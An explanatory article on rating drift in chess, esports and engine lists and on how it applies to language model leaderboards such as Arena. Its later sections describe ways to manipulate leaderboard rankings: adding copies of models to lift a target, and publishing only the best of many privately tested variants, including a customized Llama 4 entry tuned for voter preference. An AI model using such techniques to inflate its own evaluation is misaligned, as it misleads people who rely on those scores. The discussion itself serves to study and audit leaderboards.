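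Even in a healthy system, favourites would score somewhat less than their ratings predict, because every rating contains some luck. Suppose true strengths have a standard deviation of 200 points and rating errors have a standard deviation of 80. Two players with a published gap of 200 points then have a real gap of 172 on average, and the favourite scores 73% instead of 76%. Regan notes that the shortfall remaining in Sonas's simulated corrections is about what Glickman's work on rating uncertainty would predict, but the rest of the shortfall needed another explanation.

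Sonas blamed the formula for first ratings. In 2010–2013, nearly half of newcomers started between 1600 and 1899. The lowest first ratings were too low and the highest were too high, so newcomers' gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Later, most newcomers started far lower, most often between 1000 and 1199, and immediately took points from established players. Those players became underrated in turn and took points from their next opponents. Grandmasters noticed last because they mostly play each other, but the number of players rated 2600 or above fell from 269 in November 2020 to 234 in October 2023.

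The engine-based method gave nearly the same estimate of the distortion. In Regan's earlier data, the relation between ratings and the share of moves matching the engine's choice was linear, but it stopped being linear when he extended the data down to 1000. Using a related measure, he estimated that players rated from 1000 to 2000 should have been rated from 1335 to 2000. Sonas's results implied a range of 1400 to 2000. The agreement is persuasive because Sonas's estimate comes from game results and Regan's from moves, though Regan had few reliable games below 1500 and thought the size of the correction was still debatable.

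### FIDE's correction and what followed

FIDE adopted most of Sonas's proposals on 1 March 2024. Every player below 2000 received a one-off increase, which FIDE defined as

increase = 0.40 × (2000 − rating)

A rating of 1000 became 1400, 1500 became 1700, and 1900 became 1940. About 350,000 players gained points and close to 70,000 kept their ratings, according to Chess.com's *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300,000 players*. Sonas called this a compression, since it moves published ratings closer together to match real differences. (On a leaderboard, by contrast, scale compression is the fault itself.)

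FIDE also raised the minimum rating to 1400 and changed the calculation of first ratings, which now includes two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. Suppose a newcomer scores one point from five games against 1500 players. That 20% score implies a rating of about 1260. Adding the two draws makes it two points from seven games against opponents averaging 1586, which implies about 1425. The rule pulls the estimate towards a typical value because five games are weak evidence of a player's strength.

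Sonas expected the package to remove about two-thirds of the excess spread. He estimated total deflation at about 110 million points across the pool and expected the increase to restore about 70 million of them. He left ratings above 2000 unchanged to avoid interfering with titles, although those ratings were also somewhat too far apart. Krasenkow feared that adding so many points would cause inflation, but in Sonas's simulations on real game results, the added points only slowed or reversed the decline in the number of masters.

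The results so far are mixed. Ghita's earlier article, *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, published as vladchess, reports that the average rating fell by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025, and interprets this as continued deflation. But about 3,500 new players joined each month. On a list of 450,000 players, that many newcomers starting 130 points below the average would lower it by one point even if no established player lost points. Falling percentiles are weak evidence of deflation for the same reason. Ghita's comparison by age is more informative. Players under 18 gained points more slowly after the reform than before, which is expected if they now start closer to their real strength. Players over 35 still lost points on average. Both findings are consistent with the reform partly correcting deflation, although ageing would also lower the older players' ratings.

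Ghita also found a fault that the reform did not address. More than 80% of FIDE-rated games in 2025 were between players from the same national federation. These games help rank players within a federation, but comparing federations requires international games. Ghita used nearly 200,000 international games to estimate how far each federation's players outperform or underperform their ratings. The model gave more weight to evenly matched games and adjusted all the federations together, because an opponent's rating may be off too. Vietnamese players performed 101 points above their ratings and Swiss players 64 points below. The article promotes a book by Ghita, and players who travel may not be typical of their countries, but the 165-point gap is larger than many of the disputed changes in ratings over time.

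Regan had explained that such a gap persists because players who hold their own against opponents who are all 400 points underrated stay 400 points underrated themselves. One of his examples was Velpula Sarayu, an Indian player whose official rating was 1845 in 2023, after the pandemic had stopped rated play in India for a long time. Regan's formula, which credits young players for the months without rated chess, put her at 2398. He estimated that each master who faced her in a Spanish tournament lost about five points because her official rating was so low. He also checked the formula at two large tournaments that July against intrinsic ratings, which are based on move quality. The fields' adjusted average ratings were within 6 points of their intrinsic ratings at one tournament and within 25 at the other, though the lagging players had needed adjustments of well over 200 points.

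The rules have kept changing. Players who fell below 1400 became unrated, and a fault in the system kept some off the list after they had qualified to return. FIDE's *Recent changes in rating calculations* (2025) describes how the ratings office reprocessed the affected results, which also slightly changed other players' ratings. FIDE has also repeatedly revised the rule that treats rating gaps of more than 400 points as 400. From 2022 a player could benefit from the rule only once per tournament. FIDE removed that limit in March 2024, but since October 2025 players rated about 2650 or higher can't benefit at all. Chess.com's *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of ‘Stealing’ Rating Points* reports a Polish grandmaster's complaint that FIDE published no analysis of the likely effects this time.

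In *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025), Sonas calculated the effect of the new threshold. Players rated 2600–2799 typically score about 12.5 out of 13 against opponents rated below 2000. For that score, a grandmaster rated just below the threshold gains five points because the capped expected score is 12, while one rated just above it loses five because the uncapped expected score is 13.

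### What carries over to language models

Most of these mechanisms depend on updating ratings game by game. A joint Bradley–Terry fit has no K-factor, rating floor or bonus points, and no points pass from loser to winner. A retiring model therefore takes no points with it, and an unlucky start has no lasting effect once a model has enough votes. A frozen model also can't improve after it enters, so it can't take points from its opponents the way an improving junior does in chess. A leaderboard of frozen models with a fixed anchor therefore lacks the main source of deflation in chess.

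Drift can return through hosted products that change behind the same name. Suppose such a product scores 36% against a frozen opponent before an unannounced upgrade and 64% after it, in equally many battles. The joint fit gives the product and its opponent the same score, which is 100 points too high for the old version and 100 points too low for the new one. If a newcomer then scores 50% against the upgraded product and has no battles against other models, its score is also 100 points too low. The newcomer is in a similar position to a chess master who plays an underrated junior.

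Distortions of the rating unit apply fully to language model leaderboards, since a joint fit uses the same curve as Elo. Sonas's test also applies. It groups battles by the rating gap between the two models and checks whether favourites win as often as predicted. The test must be run on separate periods, because the fit already makes predictions match results over the whole record. If favourites won less often than predicted in recent votes but not in older ones, the gaps would have shrunk in the meantime. Models with few votes need care, because luck alone makes their published gaps too wide on average, as it does for chess players.

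Joint fitting does not solve the problem of poor connections either. If two groups of models rarely meet, the estimated gap between them depends on the few battles that pair a model from one group with a model from the other. For two evenly matched models, n decisive votes give the rating gap a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 35 points for 100 votes and 11 for 1,000. Across a chain of four such pairings with 100 votes each, the standard error grows to about 70 points. This problem affects language models from different years, and models that are mostly compared on prompts in different languages. More votes within each group would not help, just as more games among Vietnamese players would not show how they compare with Swiss players.

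A leaderboard has an advantage over FIDE's monthly lists because it can apply a new way of counting ties to every old vote and republish its whole history. FIDE did something similar on a small scale when it reprocessed the results of the players below 1400. But recalculation only helps when the counting rules change. If the site changes what voters see or which buttons they can press, it would have to ask the earlier voters to vote again.

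## How esports ladders and chess-engine lists maintain their scales

FIDE let its lower ratings become distorted for more than a decade before it corrected them in one step. Operators of online games intervene more often, but most use ratings to find each player an even match today, so they don't need a score to keep its meaning for years. Chess-engine lists are closer to a historical record. They are also the closest precedent for language model leaderboards, because a released version of a chess engine doesn't change.

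### Ladders built for fair matches

Blizzard, the publisher of the strategy game StarCraft II, noticed that players won fewer of their games after breaks of only 7 to 14 days, and that longer breaks made the drop larger. According to Blizzard's *Situation Report*, returning players won about half their games after the company began adjusting for inactivity. The adjustment affected less than 6% of all games. It made matches fairer, but a 50% win rate doesn't show that the scale is stable, because raising every rating by the same amount would change neither the pairings nor the results. The adjustment also makes a player's ratings before and after a break harder to compare, since part of the change comes from the inactivity rule rather than from game results.

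Pokémon Showdown, a free site for Pokémon battles, removes points from inactive players to fight inflation. According to the site's *How the ladder works*, a player above 1400 who plays no games in a day loses one point for every 50 points above 1400. Someone rated 1900 loses 10 points on the first idle day and would be down to about 1670 after a month, even if their skill had not changed. The site also calculates a second rating with Glickman's Glicko system, which leaves an inactive player's rating unchanged but increases its margin of uncertainty. With the site's settings, the uncertainty rises from its minimum of 25 points to its maximum of 130 in exactly one year of inactivity. Glicko's method is better for comparisons over time because it records growing uncertainty about the player's current strength instead of assuming a decline.

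Some drift is deliberate. In Hearthstone Battlegrounds, another Blizzard game, players receive a small positive adjustment after every game, according to Blizzard's *Developer Insights*. If wins and losses otherwise cancelled out, one extra point per game would raise the average rating by 500 points after everyone had played 500 games, even if nobody improved. A rating that rises with the number of games played can't be a stable measure of strength. Tian, a lead data scientist on the game, later wrote that Blizzard wanted ratings both to give players a sense of progression and to produce fair matches, and that doing both was very hard.

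Many commercial ladders reset ratings at the start of a season. Suppose a reset moves every player halfway towards 1500. Two players rated 2100 and 1700 are then rated 1800 and 1600. The stronger player should still score 91% against the weaker one, but the new gap predicts only 76%, so favourites score better than predicted until the gap has grown back. Anyone who knows the rule can convert old ratings into new ones on the day of the reset. A month later, the conversion also depends on how many games each player has played since. If a patch has changed which strategies work in the meantime, even correctly converted ratings measure performance in different versions of the game.

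Aligulac ranks professional StarCraft II players worldwide and doesn't arrange matches, so its scores need to be comparable across regions. A contributor to the *Aligulac.com changelog and feedback thread* explained that new Norwegian players should start with low ratings if the known Norwegian players have low ratings. The system quickly raises a good newcomer's rating. The contributor wrote that the harder problem was that whole regions had the wrong number of points. Such an error matters in a world ranking, though a ladder whose regions never play each other can ignore it. FIDE has the same problem with national federations, and only games between regions can correct it.

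### How the Swedish list set its level

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has rated chess programs since 1984. Its members run 20-game matches between programs at home, at tournament speed. In its 1995 answers to common questions, SSDF explained that games between programs produce only relative ratings. It had set the overall level using several hundred games its computers had played against people in serious tournaments. It believed that a computer would end up close to its listed rating after enough games against Swedes.

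SSDF kept every old result in the calculation to stabilise the list. In early 1995 the list showed 59 computers, but SSDF calculated the ratings from 41,088 games played by 136. Even so, the gap between the top and bottom ratings shrank as more games came in, which SSDF attributed to a flaw in Elo's system. Luck is a simpler explanation for at least part of the shrinkage, since it spreads ratings too far apart when programs have played few games. Mephisto Polgar, for example, had a rating of 2057 after 94 games and 1973 after 1,693.

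The human scale was not a fixed reference either. In 1995 SSDF estimated that American ratings were about 150 points higher than Swedish ones. *Chess Tiger* (Laight, 1999), a post on a computer chess forum, quotes a version of SSDF's answers that puts the difference at 50 points. The change could reflect deflation in American ratings or a better estimate.

Laight asked whether the program Chess Tiger deserved its SSDF rating of 2696, which only 11 human players exceeded. Robert Hyatt, who developed the chess program Crafty, answered that ratings from games between computers were unrelated to FIDE's. He said that if monkeys played only other monkeys, some could easily have ratings above 2800. Laight replied that SSDF had connected its ratings to human ratings through games against people.

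SSDF then lowered all its ratings by 100 points in 2000 because it judged the top ones too high compared with human ratings, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF*. The page marks the list of 4 August as the one with the new level. SSDF had already lowered the list six times between 1985 and 1989, by about 180 points in total. A uniform shift is easy to reverse and leaves every gap between programs unchanged. Chess Tiger's 2696 on the old scale, for example, is 2596 on the new one.

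But the gaps between programs' ratings may have been the real problem. A few months before the correction, Tomic (2000) argued in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate* that the top programs were rated too high and the bottom ones too low. Programs had similar strengths, such as short-range tactics, and similar weaknesses, such as strategy, so one that calculated slightly further than its rivals could beat them regularly. It gained less against people, who win and lose games for a wider range of reasons.

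Laskos (2020), in *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)*, estimated that gaps between strong engines are about 1.5 times as wide as the equivalent human gaps. Suppose an old program is correctly rated 2000, and a new one enters at 2300 but is only 200 points stronger against people. Lowering the whole list by 100 points corrects the new program to 2200 but leaves the old one too low, at 1900. The next generation of programs would make another reduction necessary. Wide gaps would explain why SSDF's corrections all went in the same direction.

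Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and co-developer of the engine Komodo, suggested in the same discussion that the problem might have been in the human scale. FIDE's minimum rating was 2200 when people made the early comparisons, and he thought this minimum had artificially compressed human ratings. He also doubted that anyone could test the factor of 1.5 for modern engines, because he knew of no recorded games between engines and people rated much above 2800.

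In the older games against people, the level depended on the choice of opponents. Sonas (2003), in *Computers vs computers and humans*, describes two events in Argentina where the program Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10 each time. One field had an average rating of 2445, which implies a rating of about 2740 for Shredder. The other field was about 120 points weaker, which implies about 2620. Sonas had preliminary evidence that the best programs scored less than expected when they were favourites by more than 100 points, and more than expected against people rated above 2600. The first finding may not be specific to computers, since Sonas later found that human favourites also score less than expected.

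The link to human ratings has weakened as engines have improved. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, counts only a few hundred notable games between people and computers under tournament conditions in 40 years, and at most a dozen for any major version of a program. Computer Chess Index (2026) instead enters engines as bots on Lichess, a popular chess site, to connect its own ratings to a widely known scale.

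### Hardware, openings and draws

A chess program plays better on a faster computer, so a list of frozen programs can still drift as testers buy new machines. The volunteers who run the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) compensate by giving programs less time on faster machines. Ray Banks defined the standard in 2007, in *CCRL 40/15 Testing Conditions (previously 40/40)*, as 40 moves in 40 minutes on a particular Athlon processor. Testers ran the program Crafty as a benchmark to find the equivalent time on their own machines. Graham Banks, another CCRL member, later gave the example, in the forum exchange *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, of a fast Intel i7 that needed only 15 minutes where an older machine needed 32.

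By 2020 the group had changed both the reference machine and the benchmark. The standard was now 40 moves in 15 minutes on an i7-4770K (Graham Banks, 2020, *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (22nd August 2020)*). The old standard had also come to 15 minutes on the i7 in Banks's earlier example, so the renamed standard allowed roughly the same amount of computation.

SSDF instead rates each combination of program and hardware separately. In 2002, its chairman used this to separate the effect of better software from that of better machines. Karlsson (2002) reported in *fritz tops the computer lists again* that several programs had gained 50–100 points in almost three years on the same hardware.

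The separate entries also show how much a new machine adds to a program's rating. *The SSDF Rating List, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) includes ten programs that ran on both an old four-core computer and a new eight-core one with a 50% faster clock. The new machine added between 16 and 62 points, or 39 on average. In 1995 SSDF had found that doubling the speed added about 70 points. At that rate, a threefold increase, from twice the cores and the faster clock, would add 110 points, and the faster clock alone about 40. Programs don't get the full benefit of extra cores, so the actual speed increase is uncertain. Still, the same improvement in hardware probably produces a smaller rating gain than it used to.

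Openings can also affect the rating gaps between programs. SSDF let each program use its own opening library, and some developers tuned these libraries to beat particular rivals. SSDF disliked this but saw no fair way to ban it, so it tested programs against many opponents, including old ones that the developers probably no longer had. An SSDF rating therefore describes a program together with its library and hardware. CCRL removes most of this effect by using general opening books of up to 12 moves (Graham Banks, *Stockfish 15 64-bit 1CPU and 4CPU Gauntlets for CCRL 40/15*). Neither group measured how many points the choice of openings added or removed, although SSDF thought it mattered less than programmers believed.

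Draws have a larger effect, and it depends on the rating formula. A contributor to the forum thread *BayesianElo or Ordo* used the example of an engine that scores 76% against another. Under Elo's formula its lead is 200 points, whether it won 76% and lost 24% or won 52% and drew 48%. BayesElo, the program that CCRL uses, has a separate parameter d for draws. Apart from a small bonus for playing White, its formulas are

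P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − lead)/400))

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d + lead)/400))

with draws making up the rest. The default value of d, 97.3, implies that two equal engines draw 27% of their games. With that value, the best fit is a lead of about 260 points in the first case and 170 in the second, before the program rescales its results.

Bayeselo's default draw parameter dates from around 2006, when engines were weaker and drew less often. Kaufman objected in *CCRL question re bayeselo* that draw rates vary with playing strength, and that assuming a constant rate pushes ratings together at the top and spreads them out at the bottom. Laskos had compared CCRL with CEGT, another engine list, which uses a formula like Elo's. The two lists agreed at about 3400, but an engine rated 2000 on CEGT had about 2220 on CCRL, so the same range of strength covered about 1,400 points on CEGT and 1,180 on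 CCRL. The lists also use different games, so draws may not explain the whole difference. A language model leaderboard with a separate parameter for ties would face the same risk if it didn't re-estimate that parameter as the tie rate changed.

Regan points out that draws can also put a ceiling on ratings. If an engine can draw half its games against any opponent, it scores at least 25%, so no opponent can earn a rating more than 191 points higher by playing it. If the engine can draw 80% of its games, the limit is 70 points. Ties between chatbots would have a similar effect if some prompts were so easy that any competent model could tie on them. If 30% of prompts were that easy and each tie counted as half a win, even a perfect model would score at most 85% against a competent one, a lead of about 300 points.

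### Estimating a whole history at once

Elo linked different periods of chess history through masters with long careers. Two later methods use the same links but estimate every player's strength at every date in a single calculation. Dangauthier, Herbrich and colleagues (2008), in *TrueSkill Through Time*, extended a rating system that Microsoft had built for Xbox games. The model has three parts:

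performance in a game = skill that year + random variation

win = performing better than the opponent by more than a set draw margin

skill next year = skill this year + random change

The calculation passes forwards and backwards through the years until the estimates settle. Later results can therefore change earlier ratings. If a player beats an unknown opponent who later turns out to be very strong, the winner's rating at the time of that game goes up.

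Dangauthier and colleagues applied the model to 3.5 million chess games played between 1850 and 2006 by about 206,000 people. It fitted best when a player's skill typically changed by about 60 points a year. Estimated playing strength rose overall during the period, with a noticeable increase among top players since the 1980s. Kasparov ranked as the strongest player in history, while Morphy stood out mainly against his contemporaries and players of the next 80 years.

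A second version of the model gave each player an individual draw margin, because some players are better at forcing draws. This improved the fit (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the results) by about 292,000, slightly more than the 274,000 that the basic model had gained by rating players' skill instead of giving every game the same odds. It also changed the ratings. With a single draw margin, the model had overestimated the skill of Boris Spassky, who was unusually good at forcing draws.

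Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* introduced the method of the same name, a Bradley–Terry model in which a player's strength can change from day to day. Between two dates, a player's rating changes by a random amount with mean zero and variance proportional to the time elapsed. The method finds the most probable rating curves for all players together.

Coulom tested it on games from the KGS Go server. After tuning each method on older games, he measured how often it picked the winner in 2.3 million later ones:

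| Method | Winners predicted |
|---|---|
| Elo | 55.12% |
| Glicko | 55.52% |
| TrueSkill | 55.54% |
| BayesElo (constant strengths) | 55.67% |
| BayesElo with less weight on old games | 55.70% |
| Whole-History Rating | 55.79% |

The differences are small because the server matches players of similar strength. Whole-History Rating did best, but BayesElo, which assumes that nobody improves, also beat all three methods that update ratings game by game. This surprised Coulom, since many players on the server were beginners who improved greatly. The best setting for Whole-History Rating implies that a player's rating typically changes by about 70 points a year, close to the value for chess.

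These tests show how well the methods compare people who play each other, but not whether a rating from 1900 means the same as one from 2000. Comparing ratings across eras depends on the assumption that a player's strength is as likely to rise as to fall from one year to the next. As with Elo's linked ratings, an improvement shared by all active players would not show up in the ratings. Ageing causes the opposite error. If the players who link two generations are declining but the model treats their strength as constant, newcomers who draw with them are rated too high.

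Dangauthier and colleagues discuss a version of this objection by Rod Edwards, who had built his own historical chess ratings. In his example, if two equal players learned of the same breakthrough at the same time and played only each other, nobody could detect their improvement. Dangauthier and colleagues reply that knowledge spreads unevenly in a larger pool, so some of the improvement may become visible, and they point to the rise they found among top players. This is a fair argument that ratings can detect some progress, but it doesn't show that they measure the full amount. Landfried and Mocskos (2025) present newer software for the method in *TrueSkill Through Time*. They contrast it with Elo, which they think cannot ensure that estimates far apart in time are comparable. Using the whole history removes errors that depend on the order of games, but not errors from a wrong assumption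 about how players change.

For frozen models the assumption is much safer, because their random change can be set to zero. Coulom considers constant-strength ratings appropriate for computers. A leaderboard could treat dated snapshots this way and allow change only for hosted products that developers may update. Programs can change too, and Coulom's example of a changing player is Crazy Stone, a Go program that improved a lot on the server during 2007.

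Both methods still attribute every lasting change in results to the players. On a leaderboard with human voters, a model's results can also change because people ask different questions or prefer different answers, and neither method has a term for this.

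## Whether new and retired models change the scores of unchanged ones

Even if voters, prompts and rules stayed the same, models would still join and leave a leaderboard. Arena also recalculates its scores from a growing record of battles. Whether new and retired models can shift an unchanged model's score depends mainly on how well the Bradley–Terry model describes the votes.

### If the Bradley–Terry model holds

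The fit sets strengths so that every model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose a frozen model rated 1100 plays 1,000 games against a newcomer whose true strength is 1400. The formula predicts about 151 wins for the frozen model. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the frozen model wins about that many, give or take 11 by chance. Its predicted and actual wins therefore rise by about the same amount, and a rating of 1100 still fits, apart from noise.

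This assumes a fixed anchor. If the leaderboard holds the pool's average constant instead, a strong newcomer lowers every old score by the same amount:

drop = (newcomer's rating − old average) / new number of models

Arena now has about 300 models, according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). If the average score in a pool of that size is held fixed, adding a model 300 points above the average lowers every existing score by 1 point, and adding 100 such models lowers them by 75. Statisticians often fix the average this way. For example, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes all scores add up to zero.

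In the dispute over mayerwin's chart, eis's claim that unchanged models must lose points is therefore true if scores are centred on the pool average, but false if the scale has a fixed anchor and the Bradley–Terry model holds.

### When one number per model is too simple

Real preferences may not fit the model. Suppose A beats B in 60% of their battles, and a newcomer C beats A in 80% and B in 70%. C's results against A imply a lead of 241 points, and A's results against B imply a lead of 70. By the formula, C should therefore beat B 86% of the time. It wins only 70%, perhaps because B is good at a kind of prompt that C handles badly. The fit therefore has to compromise, and the result depends on how often each pair meets:

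| Battles in the fit | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| A and B only | 70 points |
| C joins, and every pair meets equally often | 25 points |
| A and B each meet C twice as often as each other | 0 points |
| A and B each meet C five times as often as each other | −36 points |

Neither A nor B has changed, and A still beats B 60% of the time. B moves ahead because it does better against C than A does, and most of both models' battles are now against C.

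Even with a fixed anchor, newcomers can change an unchanged model's score, and they can raise it as easily as lower it. If A is the anchor at 1000, B's score rises from 930 to 975 when C joins with equal numbers of battles, and to 1036 in the last row of the table. If B is the anchor at 1000, A's score falls from 1070 to 1025 and then to 964.

LMSYS's reweighting solves part of the problem by dividing each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair, so that every pair counts equally. In the last row of the table, a vote between A and B would then count five times as much as a vote involving C, and A's lead would return to 25 points. Sargent and colleagues explain that the correction is necessary because, when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, different sampling policies can produce different rankings even with unlimited votes and unchanged preferences.

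Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that reweighting keeps scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities the site uses. That is right if "unbiased" means close to the equal-weight scores for the current pool, but those scores change when the pool does. In the example, A led B by 70 points before C arrived. Weighting all pairs equally after C's arrival gives A a lead of 25 points and does not restore the earlier lead.

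With equal weights, a group of similar models can still shift the scores of other models. If five near-identical versions of C join, they make up five of A's six opponents. The fit then puts B 36 points ahead of A, the same result as when A and B each met a single C five times as often as they met each other. Developers often release several related models together. On 1 September 2026, for instance, Arena added three sizes of Granite 4.2 to its text leaderboard.

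Fleisig and colleagues explain the effect through the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points according to how many others each voter ranks below them. Like the Borda count, fitting a Bradley–Terry model implicitly favors candidates with a high average chance of beating the others. When the pool goes from one version of C to five, A's average win rate falls from 40% to 27% and B's falls from 35% to 32%, putting B ahead of A. Election theorists have long known that adding candidates who cannot win can change the result of a Borda count.

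### Pool effects in Arena's data

Fleisig and colleagues studied how far real votes depart from the Bradley–Terry model, using a public Arena dataset with over 100,000 votes on 55 models. They fitted the ratings with and without one family of models, such as all versions of Claude, and compared the order of the remaining models in the two fits. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly, only noise would make the two orders differ.

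Including a model family moved other models by at most one to four places, depending on the family. Claude models had the strongest effect, probably because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken part in 14,000 battles, more than any other model. For 42% of models, including one particular other model raised their rank by at least one place.

Leaving out a model also removes its votes, which adds noise, so Fleisig and colleagues compared the effect with that of removing equally many random battles. Random removal explained only some of the movement. For 38% of models, a single model's presence had a larger effect than random removal could produce. The kind of distortion in the three-model example therefore does occur on Arena, though including an existing model or family shifted rankings by only a few places.

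Models added deliberately can shift rankings more. When Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of whichever existing model helped a target most, the target usually rose one to seven places, and in the most extreme case it rose from 19th to 4th. They suggest giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models. This reduced the largest possible rise from 15 places to 8, but the average rise grew slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

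Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, ran a related test on an older Arena dataset with 57,477 votes on 64 models. They removed the model with the largest influence on the ranking, which had taken part in 6.2% of the battles. Of the 63 remaining models, 28 changed places, one of them by ten places, and the top ten changed too. However, the rank correlation with the original order fell by only 0.03, which corresponds to about 30 reversed pairs out of nearly 2,000. They did not compare the result with random removal, so part of the movement may be noise.

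Both studies describe the effect on existing models as a change in rank, but a comparison across years depends on points. Where many models have similar scores, a shift of a few points can move a model several places. Fleisig and colleagues found that the models easiest to move by adding copies were those with many rivals less than 50 points above them. They also chart how many points each target gained from the added copies, but deliberate additions don't show how far ordinary newcomers have moved old scores. To measure that, one could fit scores to the battles among old models, with and without the battles involving newer ones, using the same anchor both times, and report how many points the old scores moved.

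### The chain back to the anchor

Retired models stay in Arena's calculation. In August 2025, Arena explained that a listed model's battles against retired models help to estimate its strength, and began including those battles in its published vote counts. However, a retired model can't be compared directly with models added after its retirement.

This matters most for Mixtral, the anchor at 1114. A model near 1500 should beat it in about 90% of battles. A vote in such a one-sided match provides less information about the gap than a vote between equals, so the site would need almost three times as many votes for the same precision. If Mixtral is no longer in battles, it is linked to current models only through a chain of intermediate ones, in which Mixtral battled models from early 2024, those models battled their successors, and so on.

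Errors add up along such a chain. Suppose it has six links with 7,500 decisive votes each, all between evenly matched models. Each link has a standard error of about 4 points, but the whole chain has one of only about 10, because random errors partly cancel. Systematic errors in the same direction add up in full. If every link understates the real difference by 5 points, the newest model's score is 30 points too low, however many votes the site collects. Arena has many parallel chains, which reduce the random error further but don't remove an error common to all of them.

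The error would affect all recent models alike. The gaps between them could be accurate while the whole group was rated too high or too low relative to the models of 2023. The problem would not be visible in the current top ten alone, only when comparing it with a list from years before.

Singh and colleagues audited records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 public models between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, but the audit found 205 that the site had silently withdrawn by reducing their chance of selection to almost zero. (The two groups must overlap, since together they exceed 243.) About 88% of models with published weights had become inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones, even though published weights make a model the best kind of long-term reference for comparing scores across years.

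They then simulated two possible consequences. The first simulation had four models (A, B, C and D) and two types of task. B beat D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles came mostly from the first type, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. In one version all four models took part throughout, and in the other D retired halfway. In the version where D retired, A and D finished lower in the final ranking, and B and C finished higher, than in the version where all four stayed.

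This shows that retiring a model can change a ranking, but a swing from 90% to 20% is too extreme to show how much retirement changes Arena's. The ranking that Singh and colleagues treat as correct also averages the old and new tasks, so even if D had been kept, the scores would not have measured performance on the new tasks alone.

The second simulation tested the effect of missing connections between models. It ran a total of 2,000 battles among seven models with true ratings between 1000 and 1450. When any two models could meet, the estimated order matched the true one. When Singh and colleagues restricted the pairings so that the comparisons no longer formed one connected network, the four weakest models came out in the wrong order. This happened because the method requires each group to have at least one win against the other, however the models are divided into two groups. If two groups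 never meet, the votes contain no information about the gap between them, and any gap the software reports comes from its default settings.

Arena's comparison network is unlikely to break apart, because new models join while many older ones are still active. It would break only if the site replaced nearly all of the older models at once. A more realistic problem is that most of the information about the rating gap between models from different years can come from one or two links with few votes.

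LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed several of the study's claims but not the count of 205. In it, LMArena promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the retired ones. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. It still reserves the right to retire a model when a newer one appears in the same series, or when several providers offer cheaper and strictly better ones. Readers can use the list to check which connections have ended, but it doesn't restore them.

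### Unequal sampling

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena showed some models far more often than others. In their data from January to March 2025, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 22% for a model from xAI, 17.9% for one from Meta and 3.3% for one from Reka, a small company. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve its users' experience, and that its published policy explained this.

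LMArena also objected to a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, saying the true figure was 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from definitions. Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models, which had 8.9% of the data, separately from models with only their weights published, which had 29.7%. Together they had 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

To counter the imbalance in how often pairs of models meet, Arena introduced an improved reweighting scheme in July 2025 that gives battles less weight the more frequently they appear. It warned that this would widen the confidence intervals and produce more tied ranks. The intervals widen because rare battles count for more. If one pair has met 50 times and another 1,000 times, giving the pairs equal influence makes each vote on the first pair count 20 times as much, so a few odd votes have a larger effect. Lists from before and after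 July 2025 also weight the same old battles differently, which can shift the scores of unchanged models if the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit perfectly.

Weighting cannot make up for a complete lack of battles between two models. LMSYS's statistical guarantees for its estimated win rates require every pair to keep some minimum chance of selection. A retired model has no chance of meeting a newcomer, so the estimated gap between them still depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Arena's current policy typically gives public models an equal chance of selection, with adjustments, and reserves at least 20% of battles for pairs of public models. This should strengthen the connections among active models.

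### Private tests and selected scores

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Singh and colleagues identified 27 such variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and 10 from Google over the first three months of that year. They argue that when a developer tests many variants and publishes only the best score, that score is inflated, because the best score is usually partly due to luck.

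The size of the effect depends on how uncertain the scores are. If N variants are equally good and each score has standard error s, the best score will on average be too high by

excess = m × s

where m is about 1.5 for 10 variants, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with an average score of 1200. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. These figures imply quite different spreads between the variants, roughly 65 and 27 points.

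LMArena objected that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary and unrelated to its data. In its own analysis, LMArena estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. The formula gives an estimate of similar size. With 3,000 decisive votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally strong variants would be rated about 14 points too high. Another 3,000 votes on that variant would halve the excess.

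Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, and a 17-point difference is what chance would produce with so few votes. But a developer free to choose between the scores could still have published the 1069. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097. This gap is about twice its standard error, so voters may really have preferred the higher-scoring version.

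If variants do differ, choosing the best is partly a real gain, and LMArena considers it good that its site helps developers find their best model. The score then has to belong to the model that the public gets, which was not the case for Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the publicly available version separately. Its current rules for early releases require developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes a model if they differ.

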